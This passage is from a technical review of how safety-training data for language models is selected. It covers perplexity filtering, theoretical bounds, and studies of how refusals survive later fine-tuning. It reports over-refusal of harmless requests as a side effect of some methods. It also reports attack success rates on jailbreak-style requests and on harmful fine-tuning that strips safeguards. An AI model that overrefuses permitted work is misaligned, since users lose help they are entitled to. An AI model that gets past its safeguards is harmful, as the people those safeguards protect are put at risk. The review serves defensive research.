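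Their theory covers classifiers that answer yes or no. A language model does much more, but it does in effect decide whether to refuse a request. For any classifier $h$ in a class $\mathcal{H}$, they prove that

$$\varepsilon_T(h)\le\varepsilon_S(h)+\tfrac12 d(S,T)+\lambda,$$

where $\varepsilon_S$ and $\varepsilon_T$ are the error rates on the source and the target, and

$$\tfrac12 d(S,T)=\sup_{h,h'\in\mathcal{H}}\left|\Pr_S[h\ne h']-\Pr_T[h\ne h']\right|,\qquad \lambda=\min_{h\in\mathcal{H}}\left[\varepsilon_S(h)+\varepsilon_T(h)\right].$$

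The source error is usually small after training. The divergence $d$ measures how much more two classifiers can disagree on one distribution than on the other. Suppose one rule refuses requests that contain dangerous words, and another refuses requests that would help someone cause harm. They disagree on 2% of plain requests and 60% of disguised ones. If no other pair of rules has a larger gap between its two disagreement rates, half the divergence is 0.58. Suppose the harm rule misclassifies 1% of each kind of request, and the keyword rule misclassifies 1% of the plain ones. The bound then limits the keyword rule's error on disguised requests to 61%, and its actual error is at least 59%. Because both rules have the same error on plain requests, training data made up only of those requests doesn't favor the harm rule.

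The joint error $\lambda$ is the combined error of the best single classifier for both distributions. When it is large, we can't expect training on the source to produce a good classifier for the target. It could be large if the same words are harmless from one user and harmful from another, but it is probably small for most requests. The linear classifiers that Cao and colleagues applied to fine-tuned models separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly, so the models contain much of the information that a good classifier needs. It is less clear whether one classifier would also handle every disguise.

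The bound gives no useful number for a language model. Estimating $\lambda$ requires labelled examples from the target, and computing the divergence would mean searching over every pair of classifiers the network could represent. The finite-sample version also grows with the network's capacity, and for large networks it easily exceeds 1, which rules out no error rate.

Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, computed four more practical bounds on two image tasks that suited the theory. All four exceeded 1 until they used part of the training data to set the bounds' starting assumptions about the network's weights. The tightest bound they could compute entirely from observed data used importance weights, which can't correct for prompts that a perplexity threshold always excludes. The bound's structure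 is still useful because it separates poor learning of the selected data from a gap between that data and the requests the model will face.

### How selection changes prompts and wording

A perplexity threshold drops a prompt when none of its safe answers is likely under the model. This widens the gap between the training prompts and difficult requests. For the remaining prompts, the threshold keeps the answers with the most typical wording, which can make the model's refusals narrower.

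Suppose every prompt in the earlier example with easy and hard prompts has four candidate safe answers. Each answer passes the threshold independently, with probability 0.8 on an easy prompt and 0.1 on a hard one. Nearly all easy prompts keep at least one answer, but only 34% of hard prompts do. The share of training examples that come from hard prompts falls from 20% to 3%. If the developer instead keeps the likeliest answer to every prompt, the share from hard prompts stays at 20%.

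Developers can check whether selection has changed their mix of prompts. Ben-David and colleagues show how to estimate a simpler version of the divergence by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. The estimate is $2(1-e)$, where $e$ is the sum of the classifier's two error rates. If the best classifier mislabels 10% of the kept prompts and 10% of the discarded ones, the estimate is 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 2. A high value is a warning but doesn't prove there is a problem, since the classifier may rely on a difference that doesn't affect whether the model should refuse.

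### When easy examples teach difficult refusals

Learning from easy prompts transfers to hard ones when the model learns a rule that fits both. Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence of this in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 20,000 Alpaca instructions and mixed in safety examples from a pool of 2,483, in which harmful requests appeared as ordinary instructions. They then tested the model on harmful requests modified to get past refusals. The attack success rate (ASR) was about 58% without safety examples and 7.12% with 1,000 randomly chosen ones.

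Such an average can hide whole subjects to which safety training has not transferred. López-Ávila and colleagues found that political persuasion was one such subject for Qwen3-8B.

Pham and colleagues also tested which safety examples help most, an approach they call behaviour-aware sampling. They found that refusals of harmful requests reduced harm more than other kinds of safe example, such as harmless answers to harmful requests. They then compared several ways of choosing examples, including spreading the choice evenly over categories of harm and picking the most typical examples in each category. The most typical examples were those whose embeddings (numerical representations of meaning) were closest to the category's average. The table gives the ASR on the modified requests.

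| Safety examples added | Random | Spread over categories | Most typical of each category | Refusals only, spread over categories |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 38.67% | 37.06% | 28.56% | 31.42% |
| 150 | 27.39% | 23.40% | 23.90% | 20.39% |
| 350 | 10.54% | 10.69% | 11.80% | 9.82% |
| 1,000 | 7.12% | 6.37% | 8.72% | 6.25% |

Typical examples worked best when 100 were used, but did worse than randomly chosen ones at 350 or more. A model may learn the main pattern quickly from a few typical examples. Adding more would then mostly repeat that pattern, while a random sample would continue to add unusual cases.

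This is at most an indirect warning about low-perplexity selection. An example can be typical of its category without being likely text for the model, and Pham and colleagues ran the typical selection only once at each size. Their method also guaranteed that every category was represented, which a perplexity threshold does not. Adding more safety examples also made the models refuse more harmless requests.

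### Examples that models forget first

Some safety examples are much easier to forget than others. Chen, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability-Aware Alignment*, trained Llama 7B on 2,000 harmful requests with safe answers, then fine-tuned it to classify film reviews, with harmful examples making up 0%, 10% or 20% of the data. They counted a safety example as forgotten if the model's answer to its request became harmful at any point during fine-tuning. Adding harmful data roughly doubled the number of forgotten examples, but many of the same examples were forgotten at all three percentages. The forgotten examples also overlapped heavily when the fine-tuning task was changed to school mathematics or news classification.

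These vulnerable examples were often of kinds rare in the safety data, and their loss was more sensitive to changes in the model's weights. Chen and colleagues did not report the examples' perplexity. Hard prompts might well be among the vulnerable examples, since the same amount of safety training would probably leave a smaller margin of refusal on them. Scoring both groups of examples with the reference model would test this.

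Their method, Vulnerability-Aware Alignment (VAA), first finds vulnerable examples through a trial run of fine-tuning on Alpaca mixed with 10% harmful data. It then repeats the safety training with the examples divided into a vulnerable and a robust group. The loss for group $i$ is

$$f_i(\theta)=(1-c)\,\ell_i(\theta)+c\,\ell_i(\theta+\epsilon_i),$$

where $\ell_i$ is the ordinary loss, $\theta$ is the model's weights and $\epsilon_i$ is a small change to the weights that raises the group's loss as much as possible. The factor $c$ rises from 0 to 1 during training. The probability $q_i$ of drawing examples from a group changes according to

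$$q_i\leftarrow\frac{q_i\,e^{\eta f_i}}{\sum_j q_j\,e^{\eta f_j}},$$

with $\eta$ as the step size, so the model sees more of whichever group it currently handles worse.

When models were later fine-tuned on data that was 10% harmful, VAA reduced the average share of harmful answers across four tasks from 34.51% to 24.82%. After fine-tuning on film reviews with no harmful data, the share was 12.35% with VAA and 23.11% with ordinary safety training. The same grouping of examples also helped another model, Qwen2.5-7B, which suggests that vulnerability depends partly on the examples themselves.

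Chen and colleagues also tested parts of the method on the film reviews with 10% harmful data.

| Safety training | Harmful answers after fine-tuning |
|---|---:|
| Ordinary training on all examples | 32.87% |
| VAA | 20.00% |
| VAA without groups | 26.42% |
| VAA on vulnerable examples only | 29.26% |
| VAA on robust examples only | 33.98% |

About half of the improvement remained without the groups, so that half came from preparing the model for weight changes, not from rebalancing the data. Training without the vulnerable examples left the model no safer than ordinary training did. If those examples have high perplexity, low-perplexity selection would leave them out too. Leaving out the robust examples also hurt, though less, so a developer shouldn't train only on difficult cases.

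### Similarity to later training data

Safety examples may also be vulnerable because they resemble what the model learns next. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, using 7,774 harmful prompts with safe answers by Llama-2-7B-Chat. They represented each example by the model's internal activity at the example's last token and measured its average cosine similarity to the examples in a later fine-tuning set. For each fine-tuning task, they selected the most similar safety examples, the least similar ones and a random set. They then trained base models on general instructions mixed with one of these sets, fine-tuned them on the task and measured the share of answers that were harmful.

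| Model and later fine-tuning | All 7,774 examples | 5,000 most similar | 5,000 random | 5,000 least similar |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-2-7B, none | 3.33% | 7.00% | 6.67% | 6.67% |
| Llama-2-7B, Alpaca | 32.33% | 44.67% | 41.33% | 39.67% |
| Llama-2-7B, dialogue summaries | 29.67% | 39.00% | 36.67% | 35.67% |
| Llama-2-7B, 100 harmful examples | 64.00% | 67.00% | 66.67% | 69.67% |
| Llama-2-13B, none | 9.00% | 16.67% | 11.33% | 10.33% |
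| Llama-2-13B, Alpaca | 38.00% | 52.84% | 53.33% | 48.67% |
| Llama-2-13B, dialogue summaries | 53.33% | 80.33% | 76.33% | 70.00% |
| Llama-2-13B, 100 harmful examples | 73.33% | 80.67% | 78.33% | 76.33% |

The largest reduction that Hsiung and colleagues highlight is 10.33 percentage points, for the 13B model after training on dialogue summaries. Part of that gap probably existed before this later fine-tuning, when the 13B models trained on the most similar data were already about 6 points more harmful on average. The 7B models started out equally harmful. Those trained on the least similar data were then 5.0 points less harmful after fine-tuning on Alpaca and 3.3 points less harmful after summaries, but 2.7 points more harmful after harmful examples. These gaps are small compared with the differences of up to 26 points that Cao and colleagues found between runs with different random seeds,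 but the least similar data did better in most comparisons.

Safety was most durable in every row when the full safety set was used. For the 13B model and dialogue summaries, removing about a third of the examples raised harmful answers by at least 16.7 points, whichever third the researchers removed. Any filter that reduces the amount of safety data has this drawback, including one based on perplexity.

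Hsiung and colleagues suggest that when safety data and later data activate the same parts of a network, later training overwrites the weights that safety depends on. Training on safety data the model already finds likely would then have less durable effects if those data resembled ordinary fine-tuning data more than unlikely safety data do. This is a conjecture, because the study measured similarity and not perplexity, but it seems plausible if likely safety data and ordinary fine-tuning data both consist of common phrases in a familiar style.

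A chat model can assign very low probability to ordinary fine-tuning data. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen et al., 2026) measured the size of the gradient that each example in the Dolly dataset produced in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Examples with large gradients had an average loss of 5.23 per token (a perplexity of about 187), compared with 1.67 (about 5) for those with small gradients. The large-gradient examples were mostly short answers, averaging 11.5 tokens, in a format unlike the model's usual longer replies.

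The unlikely examples also damaged safety the most. When Bach and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 3,000 Dolly examples, its attack success rate (ASR) rose from 2.1% to 18.4% with the largest-gradient examples, 12.7% with examples chosen at random and 5.8% with medium-gradient examples. Removing the large-gradient examples preserved safety much better than limiting the size of each training step. In a sequence of four tasks, the average ASR was 36.7% with ordinary training, 31.2% with limited steps, 10.2% with medium-gradient examples and 8.4% with small-gradient ones.

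If later training does most of its damage through text the model finds unlikely, safety data the model finds likely might resemble that text less. A developer could find out for a particular model by scoring the same safety examples for both perplexity and similarity to the later training data. Hsiung and colleagues' similarity calculation took only 5–10 minutes on one GPU. Its main limitation is that it requires that data, which a developer who publishes a model's weights won't have.

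Gradient-based selection suits data used after safety training better than it suits safety data, because during safety training the same filter could remove the examples that correct a model's readiness to comply with harmful requests.

### Choosing prompts and answers separately

Developers can select among answers without discarding any prompts, as Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025) do in *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit*. Their method, GRAPE, collects answers to each prompt from several models and trains the target model on the ones it gives the highest probability. Zhang et al. contrast GRAPE with methods that use perplexity to select the prompts themselves.

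GRAPE, which selects answers the model already finds likely, was tested on about 80,800 problems in programming, mathematics and logic, using answers that had passed a correctness check. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 41.5% with GRAPE, 36.8% with the original answers and 38.8% with answers from a 405-billion-parameter Llama model. It averaged only 31.7% with three times as many answers per problem and no selection for likely ones. Choosing likely answers can therefore help when the set of prompts stays the same, but the tests didn't cover safety.

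In a safety version, the developer could first estimate P(safe) for each harmful prompt by sampling the reference model's answers, and reserve part of the training set for prompts where P(safe) is low, covering different kinds of harm. The developer would then collect several safe answers to each prompt, either by instructing the model to refuse or from another source. Finally, they would choose among those answers by likelihood, but would keep a prompt even if all its answers were unlikely.

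Ben-David and colleagues' theory indicates why even some hard prompts are useful. If a share $\alpha$ of the training loss comes from the target distribution and the rest from the source, the weighted error $\varepsilon_\alpha$ satisfies

$$|\varepsilon_\alpha(h)-\varepsilon_T(h)|\le(1-\alpha)\left(\tfrac12 d(S,T)+\lambda\right).$$

In the keyword-rule example, the right-hand side falls from 0.60 when all training data are plain requests to 0.48 when disguised requests receive a fifth of the weight, and to 0.30 when they receive half. But giving a few hard examples a large weight makes training noisy, so it's better to collect more of them.

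GRAPE ranks answers by their probability, and the probability of a whole answer falls as the answer gets longer. A five-token refusal with a perplexity of 1.5 has a probability of 0.13, while a 50-token explanation with a perplexity of 1.1 has a probability of 0.0085. Ranking by whole-answer probability would place the curt refusal above the explanation, even though the refusal has the higher perplexity. Ranking by perplexity would correct for length, but the developer would still need to keep several different answers to each prompt to avoid narrow refusals.

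Choosing likely answers also can't remove the minimum change to the model that safety requires, which is largest on hard prompts. The safety tax may therefore be higher than with a simple perplexity threshold. Choosing likely answers can only reduce the change that comes from wording, and it helps least where the model has no safe answer of its own and even the most likely refusal available is unlikely text.

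Difficulty is an imperfect guide to which prompts matter. A low P(safe) can come from a mistaken safety classifier or from a harmless request, and training a model to refuse such prompts would make it too cautious. Developers therefore need to check the difficult harmful prompts and include similar harmless prompts with helpful answers. They can also estimate P(safe) only for prompts they have thought to collect, so the training data can still miss harmful requests that are disguised in new ways.

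## Tests of training source against later fine-tuning

Researchers can test whether training on a model's own text makes its safety fragile by preparing several safe versions of the model, each trained on different text, and then fine-tuning them all on the same harmless task. Shang and colleagues came close to doing this with a small model. The version that best kept its refusals and the version that ended up least safe had both trained on their own text, but with corrections from different teachers. A second study found that models with almost the same refusal rate can differ widely in how much that rate falls during later training. Neither study varied perplexity alone, so both provide only indirect evidence about selecting low-perplexity data.

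### Safety learned in pretraining

Safety pretraining puts safety examples into the web text from which a model first learns. Shang and colleagues describe how Maini, Goyal and colleagues did this in *Safety Pretraining* (2026). Maini's team took web documents from the training data of SmolLM2-1.7B, a small open model, and scored each one for risk. They rephrased moderately unsafe documents as safe text with more context, and turned highly unsafe ones into dialogues containing refusals and into educational articles. The resulting model is SafeLM-1.7B.

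SmolLM2 and SafeLM then received the same ordinary safety training. One pass through GSM8K weakened the refusals of SmolLM2, the small model from the earlier example. When Shang and colleagues gave SafeLM the same mathematics training, its average attack success rate (ASR) rose only from 0.16% to 0.80%.

SafeLM's safety came with a large loss of general ability. It averaged 27.42% on four tests, compared with 48.00% for SmolLM2. It scored 26.56% on MMLU, a general knowledge test, and 21.13% on CommonsenseQA, close to the 25% and 20% expected from guessing. A model this weak may write fewer answers that a classifier labels harmful, so its low ASR could partly reflect a lack of ability.

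### Five ways to make a small model safe

Shang and colleagues next tried to pass SafeLM's durable safety on to SmolLM2 by distillation. In the on-policy version, SmolLM2 wrote the text and SafeLM corrected it. In the off-policy version, SafeLM both wrote and corrected the text. A third run was on-policy, but its teacher had received only ordinary safety training. The table shows the average ASR before and after fine-tuning on GSM8K, and the average general ability score before fine-tuning.

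| How the model became safe | Who wrote the distillation text | ASR before | ASR after | General ability |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary safety training | – | 2.58% | 14.16% | 48.00% |
| Distillation from an ordinary safe teacher | The student | 1.78% | 15.82% | 48.12% |
| Distillation from SafeLM | SafeLM | 0.31% | 15.47% | 46.51% |
| Distillation from SafeLM | The student | 0.16% | 5.16% | 48.20% |
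| Safety pretraining (SafeLM itself) | – | 0.16% | 0.80% | 27.42% |

The two on-policy students ended at 15.82% and 5.16%, so training on a model's own text does not always make safety fragile or always make it durable. The choice of teacher mattered a great deal. The more durable student also kept SmolLM2's general ability, so in this case durable safety did not require a high safety tax.

When SafeLM was the teacher and also wrote the text, the student's ASR after fine-tuning was 15.47%, about the same as after ordinary safety training. In this experiment, the safety training was durable only when SafeLM was the teacher and the student wrote the text. No off-policy run used the ordinary teacher, so the results don't show whether using the student's text would also help with other teachers.

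One possible reason is that the student's text contains mistakes for the teacher to correct. Shang and colleagues looked at places where the original SmolLM2 had used harmful words while continuing harmful prompts. On-policy distillation from SafeLM lowered the probability of these words nearly as much as safety pretraining did. Off-policy distillation lowered it much less, and ordinary safety training hardly changed it. However, they show results for only five words, chosen because both SafeLM and its on-policy student suppressed them strongly, so the comparison favours the on-policy method.

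As with OPSA, corrections to the student's own harmful answers may work like recovery examples, which SafeLM's text would seldom contain. In one example from the on-policy run, the student was asked for tools that collect email addresses. After 250 training steps, it apologised but then offered information about such tools. After 500 steps, it refused without recommending any.

### What else differed between the runs

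The on-policy and off-policy runs also used different losses. The on-policy loss was the KL divergence with the student first, and the off-policy loss was the one with the teacher first. With the teacher first, the gradient for the student's score $z_v$ is $\pi(v)-\pi_T(v)$, as in OPSA. With the student first, it is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial z_v}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_T)=\pi(v)\left[\log\frac{\pi(v)}{\pi_T(v)}-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_T)\right].$$

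Suppose that the student gives a harmful next word a probability of 0.2, the teacher gives it 0.001, and the only alternative is a safe word. The loss with the teacher first pushes the harmful word's score down in proportion to 0.20, compared with 0.88 for the loss with the student first. Some of the on-policy student's advantage could therefore come from a loss that pushes harmful words down more strongly, rather than from who wrote the text. This can't be the whole explanation, because the student of the ordinary teacher trained with the same loss and still lost its safety.

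Reversing the direction of the KL divergence can change a model's general ability even when the rest of the method stays the same. Li and colleagues tested this in SafeSteer, their method that trains on a small set of safety tokens. After safety training, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 53.76% in mathematics and programming with the student first in the divergence and 49.45% with the teacher first. They did not compare durability in this test.

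Shang and colleagues didn't control for perplexity either, and they don't report it. The student probably assigned high probability to its own text, but it may also have assigned fairly high probability to SafeLM's text, since SafeLM was trained on rewritten documents from SmolLM2's training data. In that case, perplexity would explain little of the large gap between the on-policy and off-policy students.

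Distillation also had only 70% of the weight in the loss. The other 30% went to ordinary supervised training on instruction data, which included two safety collections, so the distilled students also received some ordinary safety training. A larger student, Llama-3.2-3B, was less durable without the instruction data. Without them, its ASR rose by 13.49 points after fine-tuning on GSM8K, compared with 9.87 points with them. Leaving them out also lowered its general ability from 51.10% to 47.35%. Shang and colleagues chose the 70% weight after comparing durability and general ability at several settings, so they partly tuned their method for the result they wanted to measure.

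The size of the effect is also uncertain for two reasons. The comparison gives one figure per method and does not report how much it varies across random seeds, although Cao and colleagues found that the seed alone can matter a great deal. Shang and colleagues measured mathematical ability before the fine-tuning but give no scores for these five models afterwards, so a model might have kept more of its refusals simply because it learned less from GSM8K.

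### Larger students and harmful data

SafeLM's advantage as a teacher reappeared in other models. Shang and colleagues distilled SafeLM into two larger Llama models and the image-and-text model Qwen2.5-VL-3B. They then fine-tuned the Llama models on GSM8K and the Qwen model on ScienceQA, a set of science questions.

| Student | Ordinary safety training: ASR before | After | Distillation from SafeLM: ASR before | After |
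|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.55% | 18.74% | 1.70% | 11.57% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.47% | 16.66% | 0.44% | 11.86% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.00% | 33.26% | 0.00% | 8.82% |

The benefit was smaller for the Llama models, which split text into tokens differently from SafeLM. On one of the four sets of requests, the distilled Llama-3-8B did slightly worse than the model with ordinary safety training (18% compared with 15%). To compare Llama's probabilities with SafeLM's, Shang and colleagues had to match groups of tokens that covered the same text. When they instead paired tokens by position, Llama-3.2-3B's ASR after fine-tuning was 23.58%, worse than with ordinary safety training. The student still wrote its own text in this run, but the corrections it received were garbled.

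A related experiment measured hazardous knowledge instead of refusals. It distilled Deep Ignorance, a model whose developers had removed hazardous biology from its pretraining data, into Zephyr-7B, which had that knowledge. After distillation, Zephyr answered 31.32% of hazardous biology questions correctly, where guessing would give about 25%. Fine-tuning it for four passes through the GSM8K math problems raised this only to 31.97%. A version of Zephyr that had gone through a standard unlearning method started lower, at 28.07%, but rose to 36.25% after the same fine-tuning. However, distillation reduced general ability more. Before the later fine-tuning, the distilled model solved 17.89% of GSM8K problems, compared with 32.45% for the unlearned version.

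Safety gained through distillation was much less durable when the later data were harmful. Shang and colleagues replaced part of GSM8K with harmful questions and unsafe answers, then fine-tuned the 1.7-billion-parameter models on the mixture. They tested the models on a different set of harmful requests with a different classifier, and this test gave higher ASRs overall. With no harmful data, the ASR was 38.40% after ordinary safety training and 21.40% after on-policy distillation from SafeLM. With 10% harmful data, the ASRs were 57.40% and 51.00%. At 20% and above, the two models were about equally unsafe.

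SafeLM itself was more resistant, with an ASR of 23.20% at 20% harmful data and 40.80% at 40%. Its student therefore gained resistance to the side effects of ordinary fine-tuning, but not all of its teacher's resistance. Distillation of this kind could reduce accidental damage to a model whose weights are published, but it offers little protection against someone who trains the model on many unsafe answers.

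### Models that look equally safe

The distilled versions of SmolLM2 were almost equally safe before the mathematics training, and only that training revealed how different they were. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) studied this more systematically. They made six copies of the open model OLMo-2-1B, taken partway through pretraining after about 49 billion tokens, and trained each copy on another 500 million tokens from a different source, such as web pages, mathematics or safety text. The safety text described harmful requests, gave unsafe draft answers and then criticised or revised them. All six copies then went through the same supervised fine-tuning, which included refusals, and the same preference training for general helpfulness.

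Lu and colleagues measured erosion, the fall in a model's refusal rate during preference training:

$$E=R_{\text{before}}-R_{\text{after}}.$$

Before preference training, the copy with web text refused 89.5% of harmful requests and the copy with safety text refused 88.2%. The table shows how many percentage points each rate then fell. These figures are averages over three random seeds and exclude test requests that also appeared in the safety text.

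| Harmful requests | Web text last | Safety text last |
|---|---:|---:|
| AdvBench | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| BeaverTails | 33.0 | 27.8 |
| XSTest, unsafe requests | 51.9 | 35.7 |
| Average | 32.2 | 24.0 |

The copy with safety text started slightly less inclined to refuse than the copy with web text and ended more inclined. The same happened with reinforcement learning on finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Both copies reached about 59% accuracy on the task, but refusal fell by 16.9 points in the copy with web text and by 6.1 in the copy with safety text. A second model, Pythia-1B, also lost less refusal in preference training after safety text (10.5 points) than after web text (25.3).

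Exposure to refusal phrases doesn't seem to explain the protection. Another of the six copies trained on discussions of values and of how AI models should behave. This text contained more explicit refusal language than the safety text but gave no consistent protection. The safety text, which was more protective, showed unsafe answers together with reasons against them, which makes it similar to recovery examples.

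The benefit also depended on the safety text coming last. Lu and colleagues trained two more copies on the same safety and web text, but in opposite orders. Refusal fell by an average of 20.9 points in the copy that saw the safety text last and 35.9 points in the copy that saw it first. In SafeLM, Maini and colleagues showed that safety text from earlier in pretraining can also have lasting effects. The two results don't conflict, because SafeLM had safety built in throughout pretraining.

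The effect shrank when safety text was a smaller share of pretraining. With 49 billion tokens of pretraining, 500 million tokens of safety text (about 1% of the total) reduced erosion by about 9 points. The reduction was 3.0 points at 504 billion tokens, less than the variation between seeds, and about 0.5 points at 4 trillion. If the share is what matters, a model pretrained on 4 trillion tokens would need about 40 billion tokens of safety text to get the full benefit.

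A difference in margin could explain why models that test as equally safe diverge after later training. Lu and colleagues and Shang and colleagues both tested refusals by having the models always pick the most likely next token, so a model that refuses with a probability of 0.6 looks the same as one that refuses with a probability of 0.99. In the one-logit model described earlier, undoing the refusal would take 0.7 units of later training for the first model and 5.6 for the second. Lu and colleagues didn't measure the margins, so this explanation is a conjecture. Sampling many answers to each request before the later training would test it.

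Smaller weight changes are a less likely explanation. In the one seed Lu and colleagues examined, preference training changed the weights of both copies by the same relative amount, about 0.17%. Two models can therefore retain refusals to different degrees even when later training changes their weights equally.

A higher refusal rate doesn't necessarily mean that a model is safer, either. A model that doesn't refuse can still give a harmless answer, especially if it has only a billion parameters. When Lu and colleagues used a classifier to judge whether the answers were harmful, they found at most a weak difference between the two copies. They mainly identified refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot" near the start of an answer, a method that agreed with a trained classifier on 97–99% of answers. The copy with safety text also refused more harmless requests, and its average score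 on four tests of general ability was 0.9 points lower.

### Self-distilled safety

These results leave open how durable safety is when a model teaches itself. Lee and colleagues evaluated ThinkSafe straight after safety training, as did Fu and colleagues with OPSA, Liu and colleagues with EOPSA, and Li and colleagues with SafeSteer. Several of their tests include attacks on the prompt or the opening of the answer, but their main evaluations don't include further fine-tuning on an unrelated task. Lee and colleagues designed ThinkSafe to restore safety that reasoning training had damaged, so in their work the potentially harmful fine-tuning comes before the safety training.

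The closest hint comes from the student of the ordinary safe teacher. That student learned from corrections to its own text, much as an OPSA student does, and its ASR rose from 1.78% to 15.82%. However, an OPSA teacher is a copy of the student with an instruction to refuse. Shang and colleagues argue that how safe the instruction makes the teacher limits what the student can learn from it. They don't test whether such a teacher would produce more durable refusals than an ordinary safe one, though a teacher that can steer a half-written harmful answer back to safety might.

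Fine-tuning models trained on different existing datasets and comparing how much safety they lose wouldn't isolate the effect of perplexity. ThinkSafe's safety answers have a much lower perplexity than STAR-1's, but the two datasets also differ in their prompts, number of examples and selection method. They also led to different levels of safety in Lee and colleagues' experiments. Averaged over three sets of harmful requests, Qwen3-1.7B gave harmful answers 22.5% of the time after training on ThinkSafe and 30.5% after training on STAR-1.

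Another experiment by Lee and colleagues comes closer to a suitable design. They used the same method to generate safety data from two models of similar size, Qwen3-1.7B and R1-Distill-1.5B, and then trained each model on the other's data. R1-Distill's combined failure rate fell by 14.3 points with Qwen's data and by 8.0 points with its own. But training on the other model's data reduced both models' reasoning accuracy, by 22.6 points in Qwen's case. Fine-tuning both versions of R1-Distill further would show whether the extra safety lasted, though the two would start from different levels of safety.

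None of these experiments varies only the perplexity of the safety answers and then fine-tunes the models again. A study could do this by collecting many safe answers to each prompt from a single source and sorting them by perplexity under the reference model. One copy of the model would train on likely answers and the other on unlikely ones, with the same prompts and with answers of similar length and variety. Training would continue until both copies had the same log-odds of refusing, since these can differ greatly even when both attack success rates are near zero. The study would then fine-tune both copies on harmless data and on partly harmful data, using several random seeds, and check that both had learned the new task equally well.
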